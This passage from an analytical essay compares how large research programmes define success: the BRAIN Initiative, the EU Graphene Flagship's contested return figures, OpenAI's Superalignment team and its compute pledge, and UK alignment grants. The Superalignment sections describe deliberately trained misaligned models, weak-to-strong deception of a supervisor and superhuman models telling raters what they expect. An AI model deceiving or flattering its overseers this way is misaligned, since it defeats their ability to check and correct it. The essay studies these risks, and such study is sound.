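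Independent scientists had chaired the groups that produced the two earlier plans, but this one began as a survey of about 100 people who work for the initiative, and outside researchers commented afterwards. Anthony Movshon of New York University found the plan thoughtful but unclear about how to reach its goals. "It doesn't give you something to argue with," he said in The Transmitter's *BRAIN Initiative researchers ‘dream big’ amid shifts in leadership, funding*. Joshua Sanes, a member of the original working group, doubted that Americans could achieve the goals in ten years under current political conditions. The Trump administration had recently removed one of the initiative's two leaders, and an acting director held the other post.

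### The case for building tools

People can test a tool without agreeing on a theory of the brain. If engineers promise a probe that records from 1,000 neurons, another laboratory can try it and check how many it records. The working group wanted toolmakers to compare each new method with existing ones for effectiveness, reliability, practicality and cost. Such tests provide the quick and reliable feedback that Richard Nelson thought a technology needs to improve.

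One of the group's examples was a protein that makes neurons light up when they are active. Scientists published the first version in 1997. A later version, GCaMP6, took about five years of concentrated work and cost about $10 million. The basic method was the same, but the improvements made it useful to far more laboratories. Scientists who want to publish discoveries have little reason to spend years on such improvements, so a programme can help by paying for them.

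Tools can also outlast the ideas that led people to build them. If scientists map a circuit because they think it stores memories, and later find that it doesn't, they can still use the map to study something else. The working group pointed out that about half of the papers based on the Hubble Space Telescope use archived data and don't involve the team that planned the observations. A simulation built around one theory of the brain is more likely to lose its value if the theory fails.

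This advantage is limited because people need some theory to decide which tools to build. The working group chose to focus on circuits, meaning groups of thousands or millions of connected neurons, rather than on single molecules or whole brain regions. If the important processes happen at another level, many of the new tools will be less useful.

### What tool building leaves unsolved

Engineers can meet a specification and still build something few people need. Newsome says neuroscientists are still debating whether they need a map of every connection in a brain or only of its broader patterns. If the broader patterns are enough, much of the money spent on the most detailed maps will have gone to unnecessary precision. Counting a tool's users helps to settle such questions, but only after someone has paid for the tool. The working group's remedy was to fund toolmakers and experimenters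 together, so that people who might use an instrument could influence its design. This reduces the risk, although experimenters who share the grant are not entirely independent judges of whether the tool is needed.

Upkeep is a more predictable problem. In 2014 the planners warned that storing, checking and updating shared data would need its own funding. By late 2025 the initiative's data filled nearly 12 petabytes (12 million gigabytes) in nine unconnected repositories. John Ngai, the initiative's director, expects the total to reach exabytes, or thousands of petabytes. Brain data are also harder to maintain than human genome data because they include images, electrical recordings and lists of active genes, often in different formats.

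Maintaining old data therefore draws on the same budget as new research, and a new instrument is easier to present to Congress than another year of database maintenance. EBRAINS has the same difficulty with its temporary grants. A funder could reduce the problem by setting aside money for upkeep before approving a tool, or by saying in advance how few users would justify closing it.

The most serious objection is that scientists may complete all the tools without answering the original question. Newsome compares neuroscientists to engineers trying to work out what an unknown device does. They need a list of its parts, a circuit diagram, ways to measure its signals, ways to change them, and a theory of how it works. The initiative has made impressive progress on the parts list and on measuring signals, and some progress on the circuit diagram and on changing signals. But nobody can specify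 the theory in advance the way they can specify a probe or a catalogue.

Better data make some theories easier to reject. The working group noted that tracing a circuit's connections can rule out some of the explanations that fit researchers' recordings. A programme can fund such tests and count how many it has completed. But scientists still have to propose the right explanation, and neither more recordings nor a larger budget guarantees that they will.

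## The Graphene Flagship, funded on the same terms as the Human Brain Project

In January 2013 the European Commission chose two flagships, the Human Brain Project and a programme to develop uses for graphene. Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick, with its atoms arranged in hexagons. It is the thinnest and strongest material known, conducts heat better than any other, and is almost transparent. Andre Geim and Kostya Novoselov first isolated it in Manchester in 2004, using sticky tape, and won a Nobel Prize for this in 2010.

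The Commission eventually paid €401 million for the Graphene Flagship and about €406 million for the Human Brain Project, out of the €1 billion announced for each. But the graphene researchers had a different kind of task, which was to bring to market a material whose main properties physicists already knew.

The Graphene Flagship's goal has no endpoint either. Its mission, as reprinted in its *Ten years of research, innovation and collaboration*, was to bring graphene and similar materials to a point where they "can revolutionise multiple industries". Nobody can check whether a material could revolutionise an industry that it hasn't yet changed. However, the flagship's 2013 agreement with the Commission also contained 106 narrower targets in eleven fields, so its managers could at least count how many they had met.

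### From universities to companies

Jari Kinaret, a Finnish physicist at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, was recruiting partners by 2010, and nine scientists wrote the first proposal. Kinaret directed the flagship for ten years, and Chalmers coordinated it. The flagship divided its research into work packages. Each had its own leader and a team from several institutions, and covered a field such as sensors or energy storage. In 2014 the flagship held an open competition that brought in 65 new partners.

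The flagship's managers describe the move towards industry in terms of technology readiness levels, a scale from 1 to 9. At level 1, scientists have observed a basic principle. At level 4 a device works in the laboratory, at level 6 a prototype works in realistic conditions, and at level 9 the finished system works in use. A graphene heater for aircraft wings, for example, might reach level 4 when it melts ice on a laboratory bench, level 6 when it keeps part of a wing clear in an icing wind tunnel, and level 9 when airliners fly with it. The scale measures only technical maturity, so a level 9 heater could still be too expensive for any airline to buy.

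This table gives the Commission's payments and how the flagship divided its budget. The remainder of each budget went on administration and services.

| Phase | Commission's payment | Fundamental research | Applied research | Development at high readiness levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up, from 2013 | €54 million | 23% | 67% | – |
| Core 1, from 2016 | €89 million | 22% | 68% | – |
| Core 2, from 2018 | €88 million | 16% | 61% | 12% |
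| Core 3, from 2020 | €150 million | 14% | 45% | 30% |
| Pilot production line, from 2020 | €20 million | – | – | 93% |

Most of the high-readiness money went to "spearhead" projects, which were usually led by companies and had to produce prototypes at level 6 or above. The flagship chose 11 of these from 46 proposals for the third core phase. It also hired eight business developers to find companies that might use the research. Companies' share of the budget rose from less than a fifth at the start to 31% in the last phase, when they made up 48% of the partners.

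The flagship had promised from the start to reach the market, so its goal stayed the same and only the emphasis changed. The researchers did widen their subject from graphene to include other materials one or a few atoms thick. Kinaret told Chemistry World (2023) that about 6,000 such materials are known, but scientists have studied only 100 or so in any detail.

The flagship's account of its funding is less convincing. The flagship reports that Europe met and probably exceeded the €1 billion target, but it counts all public funding for graphene and related materials in Europe between 2005 and 2022, about €2 billion. That period begins eight years before the flagship did, and the total includes any EU project with "graphene" in its title or objectives. The flagship's own projects account for about a fifth of the total.

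### Papers, patents and products

In September 2023 Kinaret counted more than 5,000 publications, 83 patents, over 100 products and 17 spin-off companies, according to Science|Business' *The Ecosystem* (2023). The European Commission's *Graphene Flagship 10 years assessment* (2024) credits the flagship with 20 spin-offs, which had raised more than €170 million in venture capital, and with launching the careers of about 1,000 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers.

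The Commission expected programmes of this kind to produce 25 papers in high-impact journals and one patent application for every €10 million. The Graphene Flagship reports 100 papers and 3.5 applications for the same amount. Kinaret had given Chemistry World higher figures, about seven times the target for papers and 13 or 14 times the target for patents. Part of the difference in patents probably arises because the figure of 3.5 counts each invention once, although one invention often leads to several applications. Counting all 387 of the flagship's applications would give nearly ten for every €10 million.

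Whichever count is right, the benchmark was easy to beat. The Human Brain Project produced about 3,100 publications with its €406 million, or 77 for every €10 million. Not all were in high-impact journals, but if even a third were, the project also met the benchmark. The number of papers is therefore weak evidence of whether a flagship achieved its purpose.

The flagship also says it kept 80% of its promises from 2013. It met 67 of its 77 scientific and technical objectives, or 87%, but only 17 of its 29 targets for whole systems, or 59%. The lower figure is more relevant because the programme aimed to get products to market. The leaders of the work packages assessed their own work. One of them, Vittorio Pellegrini, also ran a spin-off.

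Graphene's largest use so far is in composites, where manufacturers add it to strengthen another material, as in tennis rackets and bicycle tyres. Manufacturers were selling graphene sports equipment on a large scale soon after the flagship began, so the flagship can't have contributed much to that market. Other companies add graphene to lithium-ion batteries to improve their conductivity.

The results were disappointing in electronics, where expectations had been highest. Companies hoped to use graphene for transparent conducting films and to replace silicon in chips. But graphene struggles to compete with the materials already used for such films, and it lacks a band gap, the property that lets a transistor switch its current off. Researchers turned to sensors and optical communications instead.

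Many of the flagship's best-known results are still prototypes. Its "solar farm" in Crete has a peak output of just over 250 watts, less than that of many single rooftop panels. The engineering company ABB and two start-ups developed a grease-free circuit breaker, which ABB hoped to sell. Inbrain Neuroelectronics, a spin-off in Barcelona, is developing graphene brain implants for conditions such as Parkinson's disease.

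Company founders gave mixed accounts. Amaia Zurutuza of Graphenea, a Spanish producer founded in 2010, told Chemistry World that her company had grown from four people to 40 and credited the flagship with much of its success. But she said nobody had yet worked out how to fit graphene into existing manufacturing, and that graphene "will hit the market" when someone does. Erik Khranovskyy, who runs a Swedish start-up, told Science|Business that investors were sceptical for a decade or more because some early graphene companies had failed within a few years.

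### The 14.5-fold return

On its website, the Graphene Flagship says it contributed €5.8 billion in added value, 14.5 times the Commission's direct investment, and helped create 81,622 jobs in Europe. Added value is the value of an organisation's output minus the cost of the goods and services it bought to produce it, and the total across an economy is roughly its GDP. The flagship's figures come from a study it commissioned from WifOR, a German economic research institute. *Economic Footprint and R&D Footprint for Graphene Flagship* (Albu and Juneja, 2023) puts the added value at €5.9 billion worldwide between 2014 and 2030.

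Albu and Juneja estimated the total effect of €5.8 billion from about €1.4 billion of spending: €401 million from the Commission for the core partners, €112 million for associated projects, €460 million for research centres and €468 million invested by companies. Dividing the total effect by all this spending gives a ratio of about 4, compared with 14.5 when only the Commission's €401 million is counted.

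More than half of the effect also comes from sales of graphene, most of which had not happened yet. For the 37 countries most involved, Albu and Juneja attribute €2.3 billion to projected European sales from 2025 to 2030 and €0.5 billion to sales up to 2024. The other €2.4 billion comes from the spending on research and by companies. The ratio changes a great deal depending on which figures one uses:

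| Effect counted | Added value | Money counted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, worldwide | €5.8 billion | Commission's €401 million | 14.5 |
| Everything, worldwide | €5.9 billion | All €1.4 billion | about 4 |
| 37 countries, without sales | €2.4 billion | €402 million for core partners | 6 |
| 37 countries, without sales | €2.4 billion | All €1.4 billion | 1.7 |
| 37 countries, core partners only | €0.7 billion | €402 million for core partners | 1.7 |

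Even the ratio of 1.7 does not show that the research succeeded. Since 2014, European statisticians have treated research spending as an investment that adds to GDP "regardless of its possible return", in Albu and Juneja's words. To calculate the direct contribution, Albu and Juneja added a standard mark-up for profits and capital costs to the laboratories' wage bills. They then used an input–output model to estimate the activity of suppliers, and added the effect of employees spending their wages.

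An input–output model starts from the equation *x* = *Ax* + *y*, where *x* is the total output needed, *A* gives the inputs each industry uses per euro of output, and *y* is what final buyers demand. The solution is *x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*y*, where *I* is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Suppose there is a single industry, which needs 40 cents of its own products per euro of output. An order for €100 leads to another €40 of output, then €16, then €6.40, and so on. The total is 100 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about €167. Economists then use each industry's usual ratios to convert output into added value and jobs.

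In the model, two laboratories with the same wages and purchases make the same contribution from research, even if one invents a better battery and the other discovers nothing. Only the sales figures depend on whether anyone finds graphene useful.

The model also doesn't account for what would have happened without the flagship. It assumes no shortage of workers or materials, so every scientist the flagship paid counts as an addition to the economy. But many of them would have done other research, and the Commission would probably have spent the €401 million on projects with similar wages and suppliers. Some of the graphene sales would also have happened without the flagship.

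Carolina Aguilar, Inbrain's chief executive, told Science|Business that her company "could not have developed without the flagship". This is more direct evidence of what would have happened without the flagship, but it comes from a beneficiary and covers one company. A better test would have been to compare the 11 winning spearhead projects with the best of the 35 rejected ones. If the rejected teams produced almost as many products with other funding, the flagship made little difference.

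Albu and Juneja's total is 81,662 jobs worldwide, including 38,400 in the EU, but the flagship's website places them all in Europe and gets one digit of the total wrong. The "jobs" also seem to be years of work rather than lasting positions. For the core partners, the study implies about 3,900 direct jobs from €402 million, or roughly €103,000 each. That is a plausible cost for employing a researcher for one year, but spread over ten years it would be €10,300 a year, which is too little. If the rest of the total works the same way, 81,662 jobs over 17 years means about 4,800 people employed at any one time.

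In 2023, Kinaret said that the spin-offs' €130 million of private funding could "perhaps" be called a 30% return on the Commission's €400 million. But investors put that money in and expect to get it back with a profit. It shows that they had some confidence in the companies, and it is a cost until the companies earn it back.

### Why it ran more calmly

The Graphene Flagship had no public revolt and kept the same director for ten years, while the Human Brain Project lost its three-person executive within 18 months. There are several plausible reasons for the difference.

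One explanation is that graphene was an engineering problem. When transparent films failed to compete, researchers could work on sensors and still be pursuing the same mission, whereas Henry Markram's simulated brain had no obvious substitute. The Human Brain Project gives this explanation some support, because even its critics found the databases and computing platforms fairly reasonable. But the flagship's flexibility also came partly from the vagueness of its goal, since a successful product in almost any industry would count towards it.

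Leadership probably mattered too. In 2014, while Markram and his colleagues were removing cognitive neuroscience from the core of their project, the Graphene Flagship was admitting 65 new partners. European and national agencies were also funding graphene through many other programmes, so researchers outside the flagship had less reason to fight over its plans. The flagship did have internal conflicts. Andrea Ferrari of the University of Cambridge, its science and technology officer, told Chemistry World that his position had "come under attack" after Brexit.

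Industrial partners could tell researchers fairly quickly whether a coating lasted or a battery charged faster. According to the Graphene Flagship, it worked directly with companies in many industries, while the Human Brain Project's ties to industry were more indirect. But this difference doesn't explain the early years very well, because the neuroscientists revolted within nine months of their project's start, when companies received less than a fifth of the graphene budget.

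Journalists and investors had called graphene a wonder material, and the flagship itself promised a revolution, so the explanation that the public expected less of graphene is only partly right. But these hopes were for the material and spread over many uses. Kinaret had not promised one spectacular result by a certain date, so when the hype faded, start-ups looking for investors suffered more than the flagship.

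All these differences favoured the same flagship, so two cases cannot show which mattered most. A brain project with shared leadership from the start, or a graphene project run by three people, would have been a more informative comparison.

### After 2023

The Commission launched a third flagship, on quantum technology, in 2018 but dropped its plans for further ones in 2019. When the graphene flagship's single large project ended in 2023, the Commission replaced it with separate projects under the same name. The flagship now consists of 13 research projects and a coordinating project at Chalmers, with 126 partners in all. It expected these projects to receive about €95 million by 2027, which would bring the Commission's total close to the €500 million it originally intended to pay.

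Zurutuza thought the new arrangement would be less coherent, because each project has its own objectives. But Patrik Johansson, who succeeded Kinaret as director, said about 60% of the partners were new, so the money was no longer going mainly to the original members.

The official account of why the flagship was founded has also changed. In 2014, the Commission's stated objectives were leadership in research, training, lasting collaboration and competitiveness. CORDIS's *Catching up with GrapheneCore3* says the Commission launched the flagship in 2013 to advance Europe's "strategic autonomy", meaning its ability to manage without foreign suppliers. Strategic autonomy became a common aim of EU policy later.

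The pilot line gives some evidence of demand. It lets companies and universities put their own graphene designs on a shared silicon wafer, which is much cheaper than paying for a whole production run. The first run had 14 customers and the second attracted 28 requests, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*. This demand is for prototypes, however, and most of these customers may never order devices in large numbers.

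The European graphene market was still small when the main project ended. Albu and Juneja put it at €256 million from 2014 to 2024, an average of €23 million a year. Governments and the EU had recently been spending about €200 million a year on research into graphene and related materials. By averaging 25 market studies, Albu and Juneja projected sales of more than €1.1 billion from 2025 to 2030.

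That projection roughly matches sales growth of 30% a year, the rate given for the world market. At that rate, the €256 million implies sales of about €63 million in 2024, and sales over the next six years would total just over €1 billion. If growth had slowed to 15% from 2025, the six-year total would be about €630 million.

It is still unclear which path sales have followed in 2025 and 2026. An earlier Graphene Flagship study predicted "increased market penetration by 2025", but any growth at all would fulfil that prediction. In presenting its *Annual Report* for 2025, the initiative highlights scientific advances and "scalable technologies", which may lead to sales but do not measure them.

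## OpenAI's Superalignment team and its four-year goal

OpenAI announced its Superalignment team on 5 July 2023, as the two European flagships were nearing their end. The flagships were publicly funded, spread over many institutions and reviewed by outside experts. The Superalignment team belonged to one private company, which set its goal, supplied its computers and could close it at any time. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. Most of the company's earlier alignment team joined them, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

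OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gives the team's goal as solving "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years. OpenAI thought superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans, could arrive within the decade, and admitted that it did not know how to control it. Companies train chatbots largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a chatbot's answers and the training reinforces the behaviour they rate highly. The method depends on raters being able to tell good answers from bad ones, which they may be unable to do when the system understands the subject far better than they do.

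### An AI system to do the research

The team did not plan to align a superintelligence directly. It wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", an AI system that does alignment research itself. With vast amounts of computing power, this system would work out how to align more capable systems, and the team would repeat the process until it reached superintelligence. OpenAI listed three steps for aligning the first automated researcher:

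1. Develop a training method for tasks that people find hard to judge. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, and the team would study how models apply what they have learned to tasks nobody can supervise.
2. Validate the trained system by automatically searching for problems in its behaviour and its internal workings.
3. Test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and checking that the team's methods detect the worst kinds of misalignment.

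The plan is attractive because people have to solve only the first and easiest version of the problem. But they must be able to trust the automated researcher. If it had learned the wrong aim, it might propose alignment methods that looked convincing but did not work, and the people relying on it might be unable to tell.

The third step comes closest to a test that outsiders could check. If one group secretly trained 20 misaligned models and mixed them with 80 normal ones, anyone could count how many of the 20 another group found. But a method that misses one misaligned model in ten would still find all 20 about 12% of the time, and the test covers only the kinds of misalignment that people already know how to create. OpenAI did not say how many models its methods would have to find.

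### An exact deadline for an inexact goal

The deadline was 5 July 2027, but the goal was much less clear because OpenAI did not say which technical challenges were the core ones. It also left open whether aligning the automated researcher would be enough, or whether that system would then have to solve the problem of aligning superintelligence. In the second case, people might have had to judge the solution before there was a superintelligence to test it on.

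In a footnote, OpenAI said the problem would not count as solved until the company had enough evidence and arguments to "convince the machine learning and safety community". This was better than letting the team's leaders decide. OpenAI set the condition in advance and left the final judgment to outsiders, as an endpoint requires, but it gave them no definite criterion to check.

The footnote also doesn't specify who belongs to this community or how many of them the team had to convince. If 90 of 100 machine learning researchers accepted the solution but only three of ten safety specialists did, OpenAI could claim to have met the condition and its critics could claim it had not. People's prior views could also affect the result, since someone who never thought superintelligence was dangerous might be easy to convince and someone who considered the whole plan mistaken might never accept any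 solution.

OpenAI could reply that science often works this way. Mathematicians, for example, accept a difficult proof once enough experts have read it and found no errors. But they largely agree on what a valid proof is, so their disagreements usually end when someone finds a gap or repairs it. Alignment researchers have no comparable rules, and they disagreed about this plan from the start. *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, a commentary on the announcement, welcomed the company's commitment but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan because its author could not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier.

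OpenAI acknowledged that it might fail, and hoped that if it did, its findings would help the company and the community "plan appropriately". It did not promise to delay more capable models if the problem was still unsolved in 2027, and it set no earlier milestones. It said it had "increasingly useful metrics for progress" but did not name them in the announcement.

### Three readings of the compute pledge

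OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is computing power, which for AI comes mostly from specialised chips. According to AIwire, Leike wrote on social media that this was the largest investment in alignment ever made and probably more than humanity had spent on alignment research so far.

The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the team's share would shrink as the company bought more chips. Many people understood it as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. The pledge also didn't specify when the team would receive its share. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), a Fortune investigation, quotes a source who said the team never learned whether it would get 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% at first and most of the total in the fourth year.

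These readings differ a great deal. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100,000 chips by July 2023.

| Reading | Chips in each of the first three years | Chips in the fourth year | Total chip-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% each year | 20,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 5% each year | 5,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 1% at first, the rest at the end | 1,000 | 17,000 | 20,000 |

Under the last reading, the team would have to do three-quarters of its work with a twentieth of the chips it would have had under the first. If OpenAI's total had grown to a million chips by the fourth year, even 20,000 would have been only 2% of it. Outsiders could not check any of these readings because OpenAI did not say how much computing power it had secured.

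The announcement was also unclear about who would receive the compute. Its opening mentions the new team and then dedicates the compute "to this effort", which sounds like a budget for the team. Further down, OpenAI dedicates it to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment" and expects many teams to contribute.

### Weak models supervising strong ones

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, presented the team's main results in December 2023. They could not study people supervising a superintelligence, so they used a small language model to supervise a much larger one. The experiment had three stages:

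1. They trained the small model on questions with correct answers, then had it answer new questions. Some of its answers were wrong.
2. They trained the large model on the small model's answers, including the wrong ones.
3. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct answers, which showed how well it could do with perfect supervision.

They then calculated how much of the gap between the small model and the well-supervised large model the weakly supervised one had closed. They called this the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

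PGR = (weakly supervised large model − small model) ÷ (well-supervised large model − small model)

If the small model answers 60% of questions correctly, the well-supervised large model 90% and the weakly supervised one 75%, the PGR is 15 ÷ 30, or 50%. A large model that merely copied its supervisor would score 0%.

The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They tried three kinds of task, including predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. OpenAI used such predictions to train ChatGPT.

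| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the best method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Typically about half, with GPT-4 as the large model and a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 | Nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, sometimes over 40% when the models were closer in size | Clear improvement, especially for the largest models |
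| Predicting preferred chatbot answers | About 10% | About 10 to 20 points higher |

On the language questions, the best method rewarded the large model for confident answers, even when they differed from its supervisor's. In chess, Burns and colleagues got better results by first training models of intermediate size and having each one supervise the next. Neither method worked on every task. Results were worst for predicting people's preferences, the task closest to how companies align chatbots, and the researchers did not know why. They concluded that human feedback alone would probably work poorly for superhuman models.

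They think the large model succeeds because it has already learned a lot from its initial training on text, so the supervisor only has to show it which task to do, not teach it the subject. This works best when the supervisor's mistakes are hard to predict. If the supervisor gets random questions wrong, the large model finds no pattern in the errors and tends to learn the correct rule, but if the supervisor gets every long question wrong, the large model can learn to do the same.

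Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's answer to each question, so the model could easily copy it. The PGR fell from around 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from around 80% to under 5% with the confidence method. This is a serious limit because future models will probably be very good at predicting what people would say. A superhuman system might then give the answer its human raters expect instead of a better-supported one.

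The researchers also pointed out that their models had learned from text by people who were good at these tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out. A superhuman system would have no superhuman examples to learn from. In a small experiment with images, a large model still did much better than its supervisor, although its initial training had used no labels. This partly answers the objection, but recognising objects in images is not a superhuman skill.

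A high PGR would not show that a system is safe, either. In the example above, a large model with a PGR of 80% still gets 16% of the questions wrong, and Burns and colleagues thought a single failure by a misaligned superintelligence could be catastrophic. They wrote that strong test scores alone would not be enough to establish trust, and that researchers also had to understand when and why the methods work.

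In the same paper, published five months after OpenAI set the goal, they asked what would convince them that they had solved superalignment, and did "not claim to have a complete answer". As one practical milestone, they suggested training GPT-4 to follow instructions with supervision no better than GPT-3's. This would be easier to check than the four-year goal, but they set no date for it.

They also listed the assumptions behind their wider plan and warned that these might not hold. They assumed, for instance, that a model fresh from its initial training would have no long-term goals and so no reason to deceive anyone. They also assumed that AI would improve gradually enough for moderately superhuman systems to help solve the problem in time. A safety researcher who rejected either assumption could reasonably have found good experimental results unconvincing.

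### Later work on weak supervision

Other researchers took up the problem, and much of their work supports the explanation about errors. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theory by Lang and colleagues in which the strong model does better than its supervisor when it cannot fit the supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives mathematical limits on the strong model's errors and concludes that the supervisor must be fairly accurate and have well-calibrated confidence, and that too much training on its answers does harm. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies simple statistical models in which the student is no more powerful than the teacher but sees too few of the teacher's answers to copy it exactly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from incomplete copying rather than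 superior knowledge.

Progress on closing the gap has been more modest. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that earlier methods produced students that were better than their teachers but worse than models trained on correct answers. Its own method, which the subtitle calls "near-lossless", predicts which of the teacher's answers are right and trains the student only on those. Learning to predict this presumably requires some questions with known answers, which people would lack for the hardest tasks.

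*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) acknowledges that the strong and weak models in its experiments differ only in size, whereas future systems may also differ in how they reason and plan. It also cites a 2024 study by Yang and colleagues of "weak-to-strong deception", in which a strong model misleads its weaker supervisor. The team started a productive line of research, but the results so far don't establish that people could supervise a superintelligence.

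### The end of the team

In November 2023, a month before the paper came out, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. Sutskever voted for the firing, then publicly expressed regret when the staff rebelled. Altman returned, and Sutskever left the board and never came back to work. Some reports said he led the team remotely, but Kahn's sources said he had no role in directing it after November.

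About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Its compute came from the company's ordinary budget, which managers reassessed every quarter, and senior managers routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. One source said these refusals prevented the team from trying its more ambitious ideas. Five sources thought the problems grew worse after November, when the team lost the only member with enough influence to argue for its share. Another said the problems had existed from the beginning.

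OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024, and Leike explained his own resignation in a series of posts on 17 May. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) quotes him as saying that he had for some time disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about its core priorities, and that "safety culture and processes" had come second to products. He also wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Sutskever's farewell was friendlier, and he said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AI.

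OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other parts of the company. The team had lasted a little over ten months of its planned four years. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and said the company needed a "very tight feedback loop" and rigorous testing. Kahn understood this as a shift away from methods for more powerful future models and towards testing the ones OpenAI was developing.

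There is a reasonable scientific argument for a shift to testing existing models, because researchers can quickly find out whether a change makes them safer. Richard Nelson considered this kind of feedback essential for improving a technology. But OpenAI created the Superalignment team because it expected methods that worked on current models to fail on superintelligent ones. If testing current models replaced research on that problem, the company had swapped its original aim for one that was easier to measure.

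### OpenAI's answer about the 20%

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. His sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares in the company or both, and some may have had grievances. But their account agrees with what Leike said openly, and it shows that OpenAI did not give the team 20% from the first year. If the pledge allowed OpenAI to leave most of the compute until the fourth year, which was still more than two years away, the account does not show that the company broke it.

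Five US senators then asked OpenAI, in the *Letter to OpenAI* on Senator Brian Schatz's website, to describe its steps towards dedicating the pledged 20% of its computing resources to safety research, or else to give the actual percentage. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied on 31 July 2024 that OpenAI would continue to uphold its promise over multiple years, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024). Bloomberg reported no figure for the computing resources used for this so far.

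The next day, in a post reproduced by NDTV, Altman described the pledge as at least 20% of compute for "safety efforts across the entire company". He was right that the original announcement expected several teams to contribute, but it promised the compute for superintelligence alignment, which it presented as additional to OpenAI's existing work on misuse, bias and the safety of ChatGPT. If all safety work counts, OpenAI could keep the promise without devoting any more compute to superintelligence alignment.

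### A vague goal or unprotected resources

The team's lack of protected resources explains its early end better than its vague goal does. The researchers turned part of the goal into experiments with measurable results, which they published within five months. There is no sign that OpenAI closed the team because its research had failed or missed a milestone. Its leaders left after a dispute about priorities, and managers could take back any budget the remaining staff had at the next quarterly review.

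A precise goal would probably not have saved the team. Suppose OpenAI had asked for a method that recovers 90% of the performance gap on all three kinds of task by July 2027. Managers who wanted the chips for products could still have refused the team's requests, but they would have had to explain how the team could reach the target without the chips. Because the team had no milestones, nobody could show that a particular refusal had put it behind schedule.

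The compute pledge was also vague, and this did more immediate harm than the vague goal did. Without defining alignment, OpenAI could have published how much compute it had secured, a minimum for each year, and the name of someone outside the company who would check it. The goal would have caused trouble later, because even a fully funded team would have reached July 2027 with no agreed way to decide whether it had succeeded.

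The conflict of November 2023 is a third possible cause. The team lost its most influential member as a result, and its standing with Altman may have suffered. The conflict can't be the whole explanation if the source who saw problems from the start was right. OpenAI's managers may also have refused the requests because they thought other research deserved the chips more. They have not explained their decisions publicly in enough detail to rule that out.

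OpenAI has continued to rearrange groups of this kind. In February 2026 it dissolved its Mission Alignment team, six or seven people who explained the company's mission to staff and the public, and called this a normal reorganisation (Tom's Hardware Italia's *OpenAI dismette il team sulla missione aziendale*). The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models, in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

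## What alignment programmes since 2024 count as success

Four programmes show how funders and companies have defined success in alignment since OpenAI closed its Superalignment team in May 2024. The British government funds two of them, and OpenAI and Anthropic run one each. None has a deadline for solving alignment as a whole.

### Two British programmes

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched a fund for outside researchers on 30 July 2025. The institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) puts the fund at over £15 million. Its backers include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, so the original £15 million would cover 15 grants at the top of that range.

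The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* asks how to prevent AI systems from endangering collective security, even if they try to, and how to design systems that don't try. Researchers can work on the first question by improving restrictions and monitoring, without changing what a system is trying to do. The second is alignment in the stricter sense. An expert quoted by the AI Security Institute says that much research remains "to make these objectives concrete". Some of the grants therefore pay researchers to work out what the goal means, which is sensible at this stage but leaves the fund without an endpoint.

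Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the AI Security Institute, called alignment "one of the most urgent and under-resourced challenges of our time" in the UK government's launch announcement. The institute at first expected to reopen applications in summer 2026. It later said in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

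The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), another British public funder, started with a more exact aim. Its *Safeguarded AI* programme was meant to show that developers could build AI systems with "verifiable safety guarantees". A "gatekeeper" would check a system's output before anyone acted on it, using a mathematical description of what was safe. ARIA reserved £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning between early 2026 and the end of 2027, with applications due by 1 October 2025.

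Eight weeks after the deadline, ARIA announced that it was cancelling this part of the programme. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that frontier AI had advanced faster than expected, so the agency preferred to improve its mathematical tools rather than train specialised systems to use them. It moved the £18 million to that work. The revised ARIA plan adds that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper had become less likely. ARIA did not control whether countries would agree, much as cancer researchers did not control how many people smoked.

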